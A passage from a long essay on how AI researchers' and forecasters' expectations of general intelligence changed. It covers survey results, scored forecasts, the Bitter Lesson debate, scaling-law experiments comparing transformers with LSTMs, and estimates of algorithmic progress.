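The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers both groups gave in April and May 2026. It defines general intelligence as a commercial system that can do at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional who outperforms 90% of their colleagues. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert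 expected it in 2050.

The experts' 50% chance of the system arriving by 2050 is conditional on it arriving at all. They put the chance of that at 80%, so the overall chance by 2050 is only 40%. On the same condition, they gave a 75% chance by 2065, or 60% overall. A straight line between the two dates puts the overall chance at 50% in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough because it combines median answers from different people.

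The institute had not asked the experts for a date before, so it could not report a change. It had asked twice, nine months apart, how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. Among the experts who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89. Although AI progressed rapidly in those nine months, 74% of people across both groups stayed within a point of their earlier answer, while 15% went up by more than a point and 11% went down by more than a point.

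Superforecasters have moved further over a longer period. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 33 of them gave a 25% chance of general intelligence by 2048 in a 2022 forecasting tournament. In 2026 the panel's superforecasters gave it an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, with a median date of 2047 if it does, which implies about a 40% chance by 2047. Part of the difference may come from the definitions, since the tournament's definition required some skill with robots and the panel's leaves out physical work.

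### Forecasts that reality has marked

Forecasts for 2047 can't be scored yet, but many shorter-range ones can. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and had himself joined the panel, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

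| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI researchers) | September 2026 |

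Todd's own forecasts on the two tests were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster missed by even more.

The mathematics forecast comes from a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences. It concerned unsolved problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. In September 2026, some 28 years before the median date, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof by its AI agents for the problem about the equations of fluid flow. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) had been less pessimistic, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or help substantially, by 2040. A single event can't refute a 60% forecast, but most of these experts evidently did not expect it within about a year. Todd had given it a 7% chance by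 the end of 2027.

Other forecasts were outdated almost immediately. When the panel's 2026 survey opened, the best models could complete software tasks that take a human expert 1.5 hours, with 80% reliability. The median expert predicted that this would rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR had already measured a model at 3.1 hours.

Todd gives a technical reason for some of his errors, which may also apply to other forecasters. He had expected a score that rose from 2% to 4% to rise later from 10% to 12% over the same length of time. Early scores often grow by a steady proportion, which would mean a rise from 10% to 20%. If a score goes from 2% to 4% in a year, adding two points annually gives 12% after four more years, while doubling annually gives 64%. Growth has to slow as a score nears 100%, but by then a forecast that assumed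 steady gains in points will be much too low.

Forecasters were right about some things, as most expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. He chose which forecasts to discuss, and the overall result fits his earlier argument, made in 2025, that general intelligence might well arrive by 2030.

Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, described AI systems taking over AI research and becoming far more intelligent than people within about two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on its measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026.

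Short-run accuracy also gives little evidence about whose long-run view to trust. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later predicted the year's progress about equally well. The two groups mostly agreed about the next year's test scores but disagreed about what high scores would lead to. Expertise in a subject may not make forecasts much more accurate either. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had been resolved by mid-2025. The tournament also covered nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change.

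### How dates can move while doubts remain

The surveys may conflict partly because they asked different people. AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI venues, while AAAI surveyed members of a society with a long tradition of symbolic research. But the difference in respondents can't fully explain the conflict, because many of the language researchers surveyed in 2022 thought both that large models were a step towards general intelligence and that scaling was not enough.

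Nor is there any contradiction in holding both views. A date of 2047 leaves more than twenty years for somebody to find whatever is missing. Suppose a researcher thinks that, if scaling is enough, there is a 90% chance of human-level machines by 2047. If it isn't, they will exist by then only if people invent something new. The overall chance is then

P(by 2047) = P(scaling is enough) × 0.9 + P(it isn't) × P(new ideas succeed by 2047)

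The researcher might fill in the rest like this (again, the numbers are invented):

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that scaling is enough | 5% | 20% |
| Chance that new ideas succeed by 2047, if it isn't | 30% | 40% |
| Overall chance by 2047 | 33% | 50% |

By 2025 this researcher's median date is 2047, the same as in the AI Impacts survey. But the researcher, like three-quarters of AAAI's respondents, still thinks scaling is unlikely to be enough, and most of the 50% chance they assign to success by 2047 depends on ideas that nobody has had yet.

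There are good reasons to expect new ideas sooner than before. Spending on AI has grown greatly, and AI systems increasingly help with AI research, so even a model that isn't generally intelligent might help people find the ideas that are missing. Researchers may also be using "scaling" in a narrow sense. Todd lists four sources of recent progress: training on more text, learning by trial and error, giving a model more time on each answer, and building software that lets it act as an agent. A sceptic could say that only the first is scaling and that the other three are the kind of new idea the field needed. An enthusiast could say that all four improve with more computation and that none contains a theory of the mind.

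In 2012–13, Müller and Bostrom examined whether the approaches researchers favoured were related to when they expected human-level machine intelligence. For instance, they wanted to know whether people who thought intelligence required a body expected it to take longer. They found no relevant correlation.

AAAI's question was also too coarse to detect most changes of mind about scaling. A researcher whose estimate of the chance that scaling would produce general intelligence rose from 2% to 20% could have answered "unlikely" both times.

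## The lessons researchers drew, and who changed their minds

Surveys seldom record why people chose their answers. Researchers gave their reasons in essays and interviews, where some treated speech recognition, translation and Go as evidence for a general rule about how to build intelligent machines.

### Data in place of rules

Three Google researchers, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, proposed an early version of the rule in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009). They argued that speech recognition and translation had become machine learning's biggest successes with language, despite being harder than tasks such as sorting documents by topic, because so much training data was available. People transcribe and translate every day for their own purposes, so huge numbers of examples already exist. Hardly anyone labels parts of speech except for research, so researchers have to pay experts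 to do it, and the experts often disagree.

They also concluded that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less. One of their examples was a program by James Hays and Alexei Efros that removes an unwanted car from a photograph and fills the hole with a piece of another photograph. The results were poor when the program had thousands of photographs to choose from, but the same algorithm did well with millions.

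Hand-written knowledge could not grow like this. One project had spent $10,000 a page to encode a chemistry textbook in logic. At that price, encoding the trillion pages then on the web would have cost $10 quadrillion, more than a hundred times what the world economy produced in a year.

Halevy and his colleagues, who made no claim about general intelligence, thought the programs succeeded largely by memorising, because a collection of a billion examples contains close to most of what people say. They also advised researchers to work with actual words instead of abstract representations that have no counterpart in language, because they considered such representations hard to learn. Neural networks later succeeded with representations of this kind, the learned lists of numbers that stand for words, so their advice about data has lasted better than their explanation of why it worked.

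### Does a program that works explain anything?

At a symposium in 2011, Noam Chomsky said that researchers using statistical models had adopted a notion of success that was new to science, in which a model succeeds if it approximates "unanalyzed data". He wanted principles that explain why language is as it is. Peter Norvig, one of the three Google researchers, replied in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* that a model's accurate predictions are evidence, though not proof, that it has got something right about the world.

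One of Norvig's examples is the spelling rule "I before E except after C". In a trillion words of English, always writing "ie" would be right 79% of the time. Adding the exception lowers this to 75%, because words like "science" and "species" appear more often than words like "receive". A large table of letter frequencies would do better than either rule. But Norvig admits that the table gives no concise insight into how spelling works, which would take knowledge of sounds and of the languages the words came from.

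Norvig had stronger answers to the claim that statistical models could not learn grammar at all. Fernando Pereira had trained a model on newspaper text and found that it gave Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" a probability 200,000 times that of the same words in reverse. Norvig repeated the test with a cruder model, trained on books published before 1955 so that they could not contain Chomsky's example, and still found the grammatical sentence about 10,000 times more probable.

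Another argument against learning came from a theorem that E. M. Gold proved in 1967. Gold imagined a learner who hears sentences from one of infinitely many possible languages and must work out which one. For some families of languages, no strategy guarantees success, and many people concluded that children must be born with most of grammar. Norvig replies that children do not have to meet Gold's standard. He adds that J. J. Horning proved in 1969 that a learner can identify grammars of the same kind, to within a small error, if the grammars include probabilities.

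These results remove one reason for thinking that a machine needs a built-in grammar. They do not show how people learn to talk, and children learn from far fewer words than a language model is trained on. Norvig accepts that people are born with some capacity for language, and says only that nobody knows how it works. Chomsky was not persuaded. In a March 2023 New York Times essay, he and two colleagues argued that programs like ChatGPT cannot distinguish possible languages from impossible ones, and that they explain nothing.

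Norvig had changed his own mind long before. He spent about 14 years trying to process language with logical rules, then switched to probabilities because he saw the limits of the old tools and what the new ones could do. He noticed colleagues making the same switch and nobody going the other way. In an older copy of his essay, he also reports that a statistical system was clearly the best at translating all of some 4,000 language pairs except Japanese–English, where it roughly tied with a hybrid. His change of mind is one of the few based on the kind of work this history covers, but at that point it concerned language processing and not intelligence in general.

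### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, who helped found the study of programs that learn by trial and error, extended the argument to the whole of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that over 70 years the most effective methods have been general ones that make use of more computation, "and by a large margin". He attributes this to the falling cost of computation. A researcher who has the same computer for a whole project can improve a program only by adding knowledge to it, but a few years later, when computers are much faster, a method that can use the extra speed works better.

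Sutton rests the lesson on four observations:

1. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their programs.
2. This always helps in the short term, and they find it satisfying.
3. In the long run it stops helping and even holds back progress.
4. Breakthroughs eventually come from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

Nobody disputes the first claim, that researchers have often tried to build human knowledge into their systems. Hearsay-II, The Many Faces of Go and Cyc are all examples. The second claim, that this always helps in the short term, is too strong. Hearsay-II had a more elaborate way of combining knowledge than Harpy, but Harpy outperformed it from the start. Translation fits the claim better, because SYSTRAN's hand-written rules beat IBM's statistical system in the early 1990s and fell behind only later.

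The third observation combines two claims. Hand-written patterns clearly stopped improving Go programs, but it is harder to show that they held back progress, because programmers may have had no better option before computers were fast enough. The fourth observation fits Go, translation and the pronoun puzzles of the Winograd Schema Challenge well.

Sutton's account of speech recognition contains a mistake, however. He writes that statistical methods based on hidden Markov models beat knowledge-based ones in DARPA's competition of the 1970s. But Harpy won with a hand-written grammar, and statistical programs started winning only in DARPA's later contests, from 1987. The field did move toward statistical methods, as Sutton describes, but Harpy's win is evidence for his second observation rather than his fourth.

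His other examples are chess, where Deep Blue won by searching deeply, and computer vision, where networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes. He concludes that the contents of minds are "irredeemably complex", so researchers should stop building in their own ideas about space, objects or other agents, and build only methods that can discover such things. That conclusion goes well beyond his evidence, because no program he mentions had to understand what another person intended. His examples therefore could not show whether a machine can learn to do that without help.

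It is also unclear what counts as a general method. Sutton and Marcus describe AlphaGo's tree search differently, so each can cite the program's victory as support for his own view.

### The work people still do

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). His main complaint is that Sutton ignores human ingenuity where it is less visible. People designed the convolution that image networks use. They also choose each network's size and layout, decide how to train it, assemble and label the data, and design special chips to run the trained network.

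Brooks cites a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45-mph speed limit sign. People do not make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. Engineers could give the network more labelled pictures until it learned to use colour, but Brooks says this would build in knowledge just as much as programming a way to judge colours would. He calls it "sleight of hand" to say that such a system succeeds without human help.

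He was right that the work had moved, but the kind of work had also changed. Someone who labels a picture "stop sign" has to know what is in it, but not how people recognise it. This matters because the designers of older systems had failed mostly at explaining their own abilities, just as Go players struggle to explain why a move is good. Convolution also turned out not to be essential. By 2020, transformers trained on large collections of images were competing with the best convolutional networks.

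Brooks also argued that the approach would become too expensive. Chips were improving more slowly, and only very large companies could afford to train the biggest networks. Universities did largely drop out, but the companies kept spending, so cost did not end scaling, as he had expected it would. His objection about efficiency has held up better. He pointed out that a person may need only a handful of examples where a network needs millions or billions, and that a brain runs on 20 watts while a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500.

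### Marcus's case for hybrids

Gary Marcus wanted to put knowledge and reasoning back into the design of AI systems. *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) starts from an experiment he first published in 1998. He trained a simple neural network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. The network then correctly copied even numbers it had never seen. But when he gave it 1111, it typically answered 1110. It had a separate output for each digit, and the last output had only learned to produce 0.

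People see at once that the task is to copy the number, but "copy the first digits and then write 0" fits the training examples equally well, so a learner needs a suitable inductive bias to choose between the two rules. A network that used the same connections for every digit would have such a bias. Sharing connections is a general-purpose design choice, much like convolution, and involves no logic or explicit rules. The experiment therefore shows only that a learner needs the right assumptions, a weaker conclusion than Marcus wants to draw.

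Marcus replied to Sutton that games, speech recognition and image labelling are closed problems, with a limited range of situations, while common sense has to handle any situation. He cited errors by OpenAI's GPT-2 as evidence. When a prompt asked where someone's clothes were after they had left them at the dry cleaner's, GPT-2 continued with "at my mom's house". When another described two of six frogs leaving a log and three more joining, it put the total at seventeen. He predicted that systems without detailed internal models of the world would "forever resemble GPT-2".

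Later language models answer such questions easily, although nobody wrote a model of laundries or frogs into them. If training has produced internal models of the world, Marcus was right that intelligence requires them but wrong that people would have to design them. If it has not, he can point to the remaining errors, such as the advice to walk to the car rental agency. The economist Joshua Gans has described why these errors matter even when they are rare. According to Econlib's summary of his 2026 paper, scaling raises the average quality of answers, but users see only the average in advance and then run into mistakes where they most need help.

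Designers can also still save data by adding structure. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025) describes a system by Jiayuan Mao that answers questions such as whether a rubber ball is behind a green cube. A neural network alone needed 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy. Mao's system used a neural network to recognise the objects and a symbolic program to reason about their positions, and it needed a tenth as many examples. With 1% of the examples, it still got 92% right. It helped that Mao already knew the logic of "behind", whereas nobody knows the logic of most of common sense.

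Marcus now argues that AI companies have adopted hybrids without admitting it. He made this case in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), and in a 2026 interview, Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, he gave Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code as an example. Current systems do run programs and use other software while they work on an answer. This is evidence against the view that a language model needs only size, which Belle and Marcus (2026) attack as "scaling is all you need" in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*. It is weaker evidence for a special architecture, because a model that writes and runs a Python program has produced the symbolic part itself, and Python contains no theory of the mind.

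### The scaling hypothesis

In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. It could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to. This persuaded the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen that size might be nearly all that mattered.

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Gwern distinguishes a strong and a weak version of the hypothesis. The strong version is that once researchers have a network design that works for many kinds of data, they can train ever larger copies, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge by itself, without a special architecture. The weak version, which Gwern attributes to DeepMind, is that researchers still have to invent the right algorithms, roughly one for each part of the brain, and then scale each of them.

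The argument for the strong version explains how a program that merely predicts text could become intelligent. It measures the program's uncertainty about the next character in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. These are Gwern's rough figures:

| What the program has learned | Bits per character |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| How common each letter is | 5 |
| Which words exist, and how punctuation works | 3 to 4 |
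| Which words tend to occur together | just under 3 |
| Enough for sentences to start making sense | 2 |
| As much as a person | 0.7 |

The early gains in prediction are large and easy, while the later ones are tiny but demand more understanding. Take the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream." A program that has not learned which pronoun goes with Janelle has to guess between "he" and "she", which adds one bit to its prediction error. Averaged over the sentence's 73 characters, that is only about 0.014 bits per character, but every reader would notice the mistake. To predict text as well as people do, the program must also get right whether ice cream melts in a freezer and what each character in a story knows about the others.

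Halevy and his colleagues had thought memorising was the best policy when data was plentiful, but Gwern argues that enough data makes it a bad one. A network can store thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would need, but it cannot store every sum on the internet. As the number of examples grows, the general method can predict them using less space than memorising would take.

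This argument shows what near-perfect prediction would require, but not that training will achieve it. Gwern acknowledges this, and had found the argument unconvincing before GPT-3 because the necessary text or computation might not exist, or abstract thought might need another architecture. Gwern's answer to whether anyone had predicted in numbers when the new abilities would appear is "Not that I know of."

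A critical essay, *larger language models may disappoint you*, predicted that bigger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. They would remain weak at abstract reasoning, and little would come of making them bigger. Models have since solved a Millennium Prize problem, so that forecast failed badly. But developers also trained the later models by trial and error and let them work on a problem for much longer, so their success is not due to text prediction alone.

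Gwern had been highly sceptical of scaling since becoming interested in AI in 2004, but wrote in 2020, "I was wrong and they were right." Gwern attributed the change to GPT-3, whose gains did not tail off as expected. Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern suggested that even attention, the central part of the transformer, might prove unnecessary in very large networks. But according to a note added later, networks without it have "remained distinctly inferior", so the choice among general-purpose designs evidently still matters.

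### Changes of mind after the chatbots

Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 and said, "I have suddenly switched my views", as Fortune (2023) reported. He had changed his opinion of the brain, which he had assumed was better at learning than any network running on a computer. His views on architecture had not changed, since he had already told MIT Technology Review in 2020 that deep learning was "going to be able to do everything".

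The University of Toronto's *Why Geoffrey Hinton is worried about the future of AI* uses ChatGPT and Google's PaLM, another language model, as examples. In an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, quoted in the blog post *Can AGI Think?*, Hinton said he had "flipped" because such systems already know 1,000 times more than any one person. They do so with far fewer connections than a brain has, which suggested to him that their way of learning might be better. He also stressed that many copies of a model can learn different things and then share them, which brains cannot do.

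Douglas Hofstadter did change his views on architecture, and he had revised a related belief once before. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, he expected that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. When Deep Blue played Garry Kasparov in 1996, he decided that chess did not require deep thought, and he did not change his opinion of machines.

The chatbots affected Hofstadter differently. In 2023 he said he had never believed that a neural network working only in the forward direction could think deeply, and that this showed he had been naive, according to The Decoder. In such a network, signals pass from input to output without looping back, and Hofstadter had spent much of his career arguing that loops are essential to a mind. He may have conceded too much, because a language model produces each word in one forward pass but then takes that word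 as part of its input for the next, so the whole process does contain a loop.

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, complained in 2019 that AI systems were "brittle, data-hungry" and unable to adapt to new tasks without much human help. He published a set of puzzles that year to measure the problem. Each shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, so memorising old ones should not help much. GPT-3 solved none of them, and GPT-4o solved about 5% four years later.

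In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computation. Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks, but said o3 was not generally intelligent, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He wrote that a larger GPT-4 could not have done it and that the result proved "architecture is everything". He guessed that o3 searched through many possible chains of reasoning. OpenAI's researchers described it as a language model they had trained by trial and error to reason at length, which would make it an example of Sutton's lesson. OpenAI had also trained it on some of Chollet's public puzzles, and that training may account for part of its score.

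### Doubts among scaling's early believers

Ilya Sutskever helped build AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI. Looking back on the rise of neural networks, he said that researchers had the ideas and only lacked data, computation and the "conviction" that combining them would work. By November 2025 he was calling the years since 2020 an age of scaling that was coming to an end. He no longer believed that making everything 100 times larger would transform AI, according to a quotation in the blog post "AGI, ASI, A*I". His reason was that models do very well on tests but generalise much worse than people. He still believed in neural networks and expected new research to need very large computers.

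Sutton went further in a podcast interview in September 2025, saying that language models were the wrong starting point. He argued that they learn to imitate what people write, while an intelligent agent has goals and learns from the results of its actions. This sounded like a reversal to many of his readers, since language models were the most successful product of scaling. Sutton sees them as a mixed case, because they use enormous computation but get their knowledge from people. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another example of his lesson. He told *Nature*, in the article that Scientific American reprinted, that the lesson "still applies to today's AI" and that adding hand-made symbolic parts was probably a mistake.

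People now cite the Bitter Lesson to support opposite forecasts. Those who want to scale language models cite it because training on text uses more computation than any earlier method. Sutton cites it against scaling them because the text contains human knowledge. The lesson doesn't help much in choosing between these forecasts, because one reading will be confirmed if language models keep improving and the other if something else replaces them.

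At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, said that language models would never reach human-level intelligence. He explained their success by saying that "language is easy" (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). The people who coined "AI-complete" had given language as their main example of a hard problem. LeCun in effect named the physical world as the hard problem instead, observing that machines could pass the bar exam but that there were no household robots.

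LeCun wants machines to learn a "world model" from video so that they can predict the consequences of their actions. His approach relies partly on special architecture, since engineers would design a separate part for prediction. But the machine would learn the contents of that part, so rejecting language models did not bring him any closer to hand-written rules. He has also called the methods that Marcus recommends incompatible with how neural networks learn.

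Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the same meeting that current systems were "nowhere near" general intelligence. He gave a 50% chance of reaching it within the decade and thought that "one or two more breakthroughs" might be needed. The missing capabilities he listed were learning from a few examples, learning continuously, better long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. His view is close to the weak scaling hypothesis that Gwern had attributed to DeepMind in 2020. Even after DeepMind built AlphaGo and Gemini, he evidently did not think scale alone was enough.

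### Those who say it has arrived

In October 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, and Peter Norvig argued in the magazine *Noema* that general intelligence already existed. They compared the language models of the time with ENIAC, the 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but could in principle run any program. They based their claim on the models' breadth, and no single solved task would have been enough for them. Earlier AI systems had each done one job, while the new models could discuss almost any topic in many languages and do tasks they hadn't been trained for, if the user explained what to do.

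By then, speech and translation had helped move Norvig from logical rules to statistics, and chatbots had led him to the view that a statistical system was generally intelligent.

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields range from philosophy to machine learning, reached a similar conclusion in *Nature* in 2026. They argued that critics ask more of machines than of people, since nobody expects a generally intelligent person to master every subject or never make odd mistakes.

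Hassabis could accept most of their evidence and still disagree, because he requires a system to have all human cognitive abilities, including the highest creativity. In January 2026 he said that solving hard equations would not be enough, and that a machine would also have to propose important conjectures of its own. By that standard, even OpenAI's solution of the fluid-flow problem in September did not establish general intelligence, because people had posed the problem. The definition that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig use hardly requires such a result.

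### Fame, hindsight and money

Journalists quote famous researchers, and those who change sides make better stories. Thousands of lesser-known researchers may have changed their minds gradually, or not at all, without anyone interviewing them. The famous researchers also disagree with one another, despite their knowledge of the field. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often disagree widely about how soon general intelligence will arrive.

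Researchers' memories of their earlier views can also be unreliable. Gwern recalls that most researchers at first dismissed GPT-3 as disappointing and wasteful, but half a year later many were "scrambling" to explain that they had predicted its success all along. Dated statements from before the event, such as Chollet's 2019 complaint or Hofstadter's 1979 book, are therefore better evidence of what people believed than their later recollections.

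Financial interests make some of these statements harder to weigh. LeCun left Meta to found a company that builds an alternative to language models, and Sutskever founded one that cannot match the largest firms' spending on computers, so both have a reason to say that the next advance will come from ideas. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic raise money to scale language models, and both have said that human-level AI is close or already here. Amodei said at the Davos meeting that models would do the work of all software developers within a year. Hassabis also sells language models, so his statement that they are nowhere near general intelligence does not promote his own product. Hofstadter had no product to promote, and he found his own conclusion depressing.

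## Experiments that separate architecture from scale

Chollet thought o3 proved that "architecture is everything", while its makers described it as a language model with extra training. The history of the four tasks can't settle such disagreements, because new designs and faster chips usually arrived together. To find out which caused the improvement, researchers have to train different designs on the same data with the same amount of computation, and repeat the comparison at several sizes in case the ranking changes.

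### Scaling laws

Language models are convenient for these experiments because they are trained on the same task, predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), and scored by the same measure, the *loss*. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0, and one that always gave it a probability of 1/10 would have a loss of about 2.3.

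As developers add computation, the loss tends to fall along a smooth curve known as a scaling law:

loss = E + A × C^(−α)

C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. E is the loss that no model can avoid, because nobody can be certain what a writer will say next. A and α depend on the design and the data. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, put E at 1.9 and α at 0.093 for small transformers. With that exponent, ten times the computation removes only about 19% of the avoidable loss. If a model starts with a loss of 3.9, the curve continues like this:

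| Computation | Avoidable loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 2.00 | 3.90 |
| 10× | 1.61 | 3.51 |
| 100× | 1.30 | 3.20 |
| 1,000× | 1.05 | 2.95 |

Halving the avoidable loss takes about 1,700 times the computation.

A better design can lower A, which saves the same proportion of computation at every scale. It can also raise α, in which case the saving grows with scale. Suppose one design has an α of 0.10 and another 0.08 (the numbers are invented). To halve its avoidable loss, the first needs about 1,000 times as much computation and the second about 5,800 times as much. If both start with the same avoidable loss for the same computation, the first is nearly six times as efficient after one halving and 32 times as efficient after two. A test on small models alone could easily miss this growing advantage.

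### Transformers against LSTMs

Before the transformer, the leading network for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which Google used for neural translation in 2016. An LSTM processes text one word at a time and keeps a running summary of fixed size, while a transformer can use attention to access any earlier word directly.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that LSTMs predicted the first words of a passage about as well as transformers of the same size. But the LSTMs stopped improving after about 100 tokens, while the transformers continued to benefit from the earlier text. The transformer's proportions had little effect on its loss, and a network with six wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

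Yi Tay and colleagues at Google extended the comparison to ten designs in 2022, including several transformer variants and some convolutional networks. The best design depended on model size, and some that did well at small sizes improved little when made larger. The original transformer scaled best overall, although others beat it at particular sizes.

Results for the older tasks are mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 speech study by Droppo and Elibol in which transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs. They also cite a 2022 translation study by Bansal and colleagues in which architecture made little difference to the rate of improvement.

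Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs, modern transformers and "retro" transformers, which lacked four refinements added since 2017. The modern and retro transformers improved at nearly the same rate as computation increased, so the refinements gave a roughly fixed saving. The LSTMs improved more slowly. They needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformers to reduce the avoidable loss to 3.4, and 29 times as much to reduce it to 2.5. If the curves continue, the gap would reach 352 times at the amounts of computation typical of 2023.

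That last figure is extrapolated from transformers with at most 29 million parameters, about 6,000 times fewer than GPT-3. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers well but hardly any time on large LSTMs, so better training settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap.

If the estimate is roughly right, the choice of design mattered a great deal, but its effect was like multiplying the computing budget. The computing budgets of notable models have grown about 4.1 times a year, and at that rate they grow 352-fold in roughly four years. An LSTM might eventually have caught up with any given transformer, while newer transformers moved further ahead. Even then, the LSTM might not have had the same abilities as the transformer it matched. Kaplan's 2020 result suggests that an LSTM with the same average loss would be worse at using information from several pages earlier,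 which translating whole documents requires.

Neither design contains a grammar or a theory of meaning. The LSTM is arguably closer to how people listen, since it processes words in order and keeps only a summary of them. The largest architectural gain in these experiments therefore came from dropping a plausible assumption about how language processing works.

### Measuring algorithmic progress

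Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less computation a newer method needs to perform as well as an older one. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) describes a 2013 study by Katja Grace of several fields, including chess and Go. Grace found that gains from better algorithms had been 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware, or a third to a half of the total gains. She considered these figures optimistic, because people tend to study problems on which progress is fast.

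For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace this to particular changes and could account for about 3,360 times:

| Change | Estimated saving at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352× |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7× |
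| Smaller changes combined | 2.6× |

Because savings in computation multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare the logarithms of those savings. On that scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of the gain they could explain. Most of the rest comes from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, which required no new design. Partly because their experiments were small, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers in 2020 to put most of their extra computation into larger models. DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that model size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate.

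By contrast, *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), attributes most efficiency gains to many small improvements rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer. The disagreement comes partly from the choice of starting point, because a count that begins after the transformer's introduction in 2017 includes only the smaller changes. Gundlach and colleagues show that one series of increasingly large transformers, all with the same efficiency improvement, appears to gain 63% a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs but nothing when compared with plain transformers.

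The measured saving from new methods also depends on the scale at which developers compare them with old ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, so the new methods appear to be 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company tried the new methods on the 2025 budget, it might find them only 2.5 times as efficient. The difference comes from scale but is counted as algorithmic progress in the usual calculation. Davidson thinks this error is small from one year to the next but can become large over a decade.

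### About sixfold a year

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used scores on tests of ability instead of loss. It combined 1,324 results from 179 models and 38 benchmarks by placing each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on one scale. A model should score about 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability, and the further its capability exceeds the difficulty, the closer its score should get to 100%. Zero on the scale is the difficulty of WinoGrande, the large set of pronoun questions. The original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

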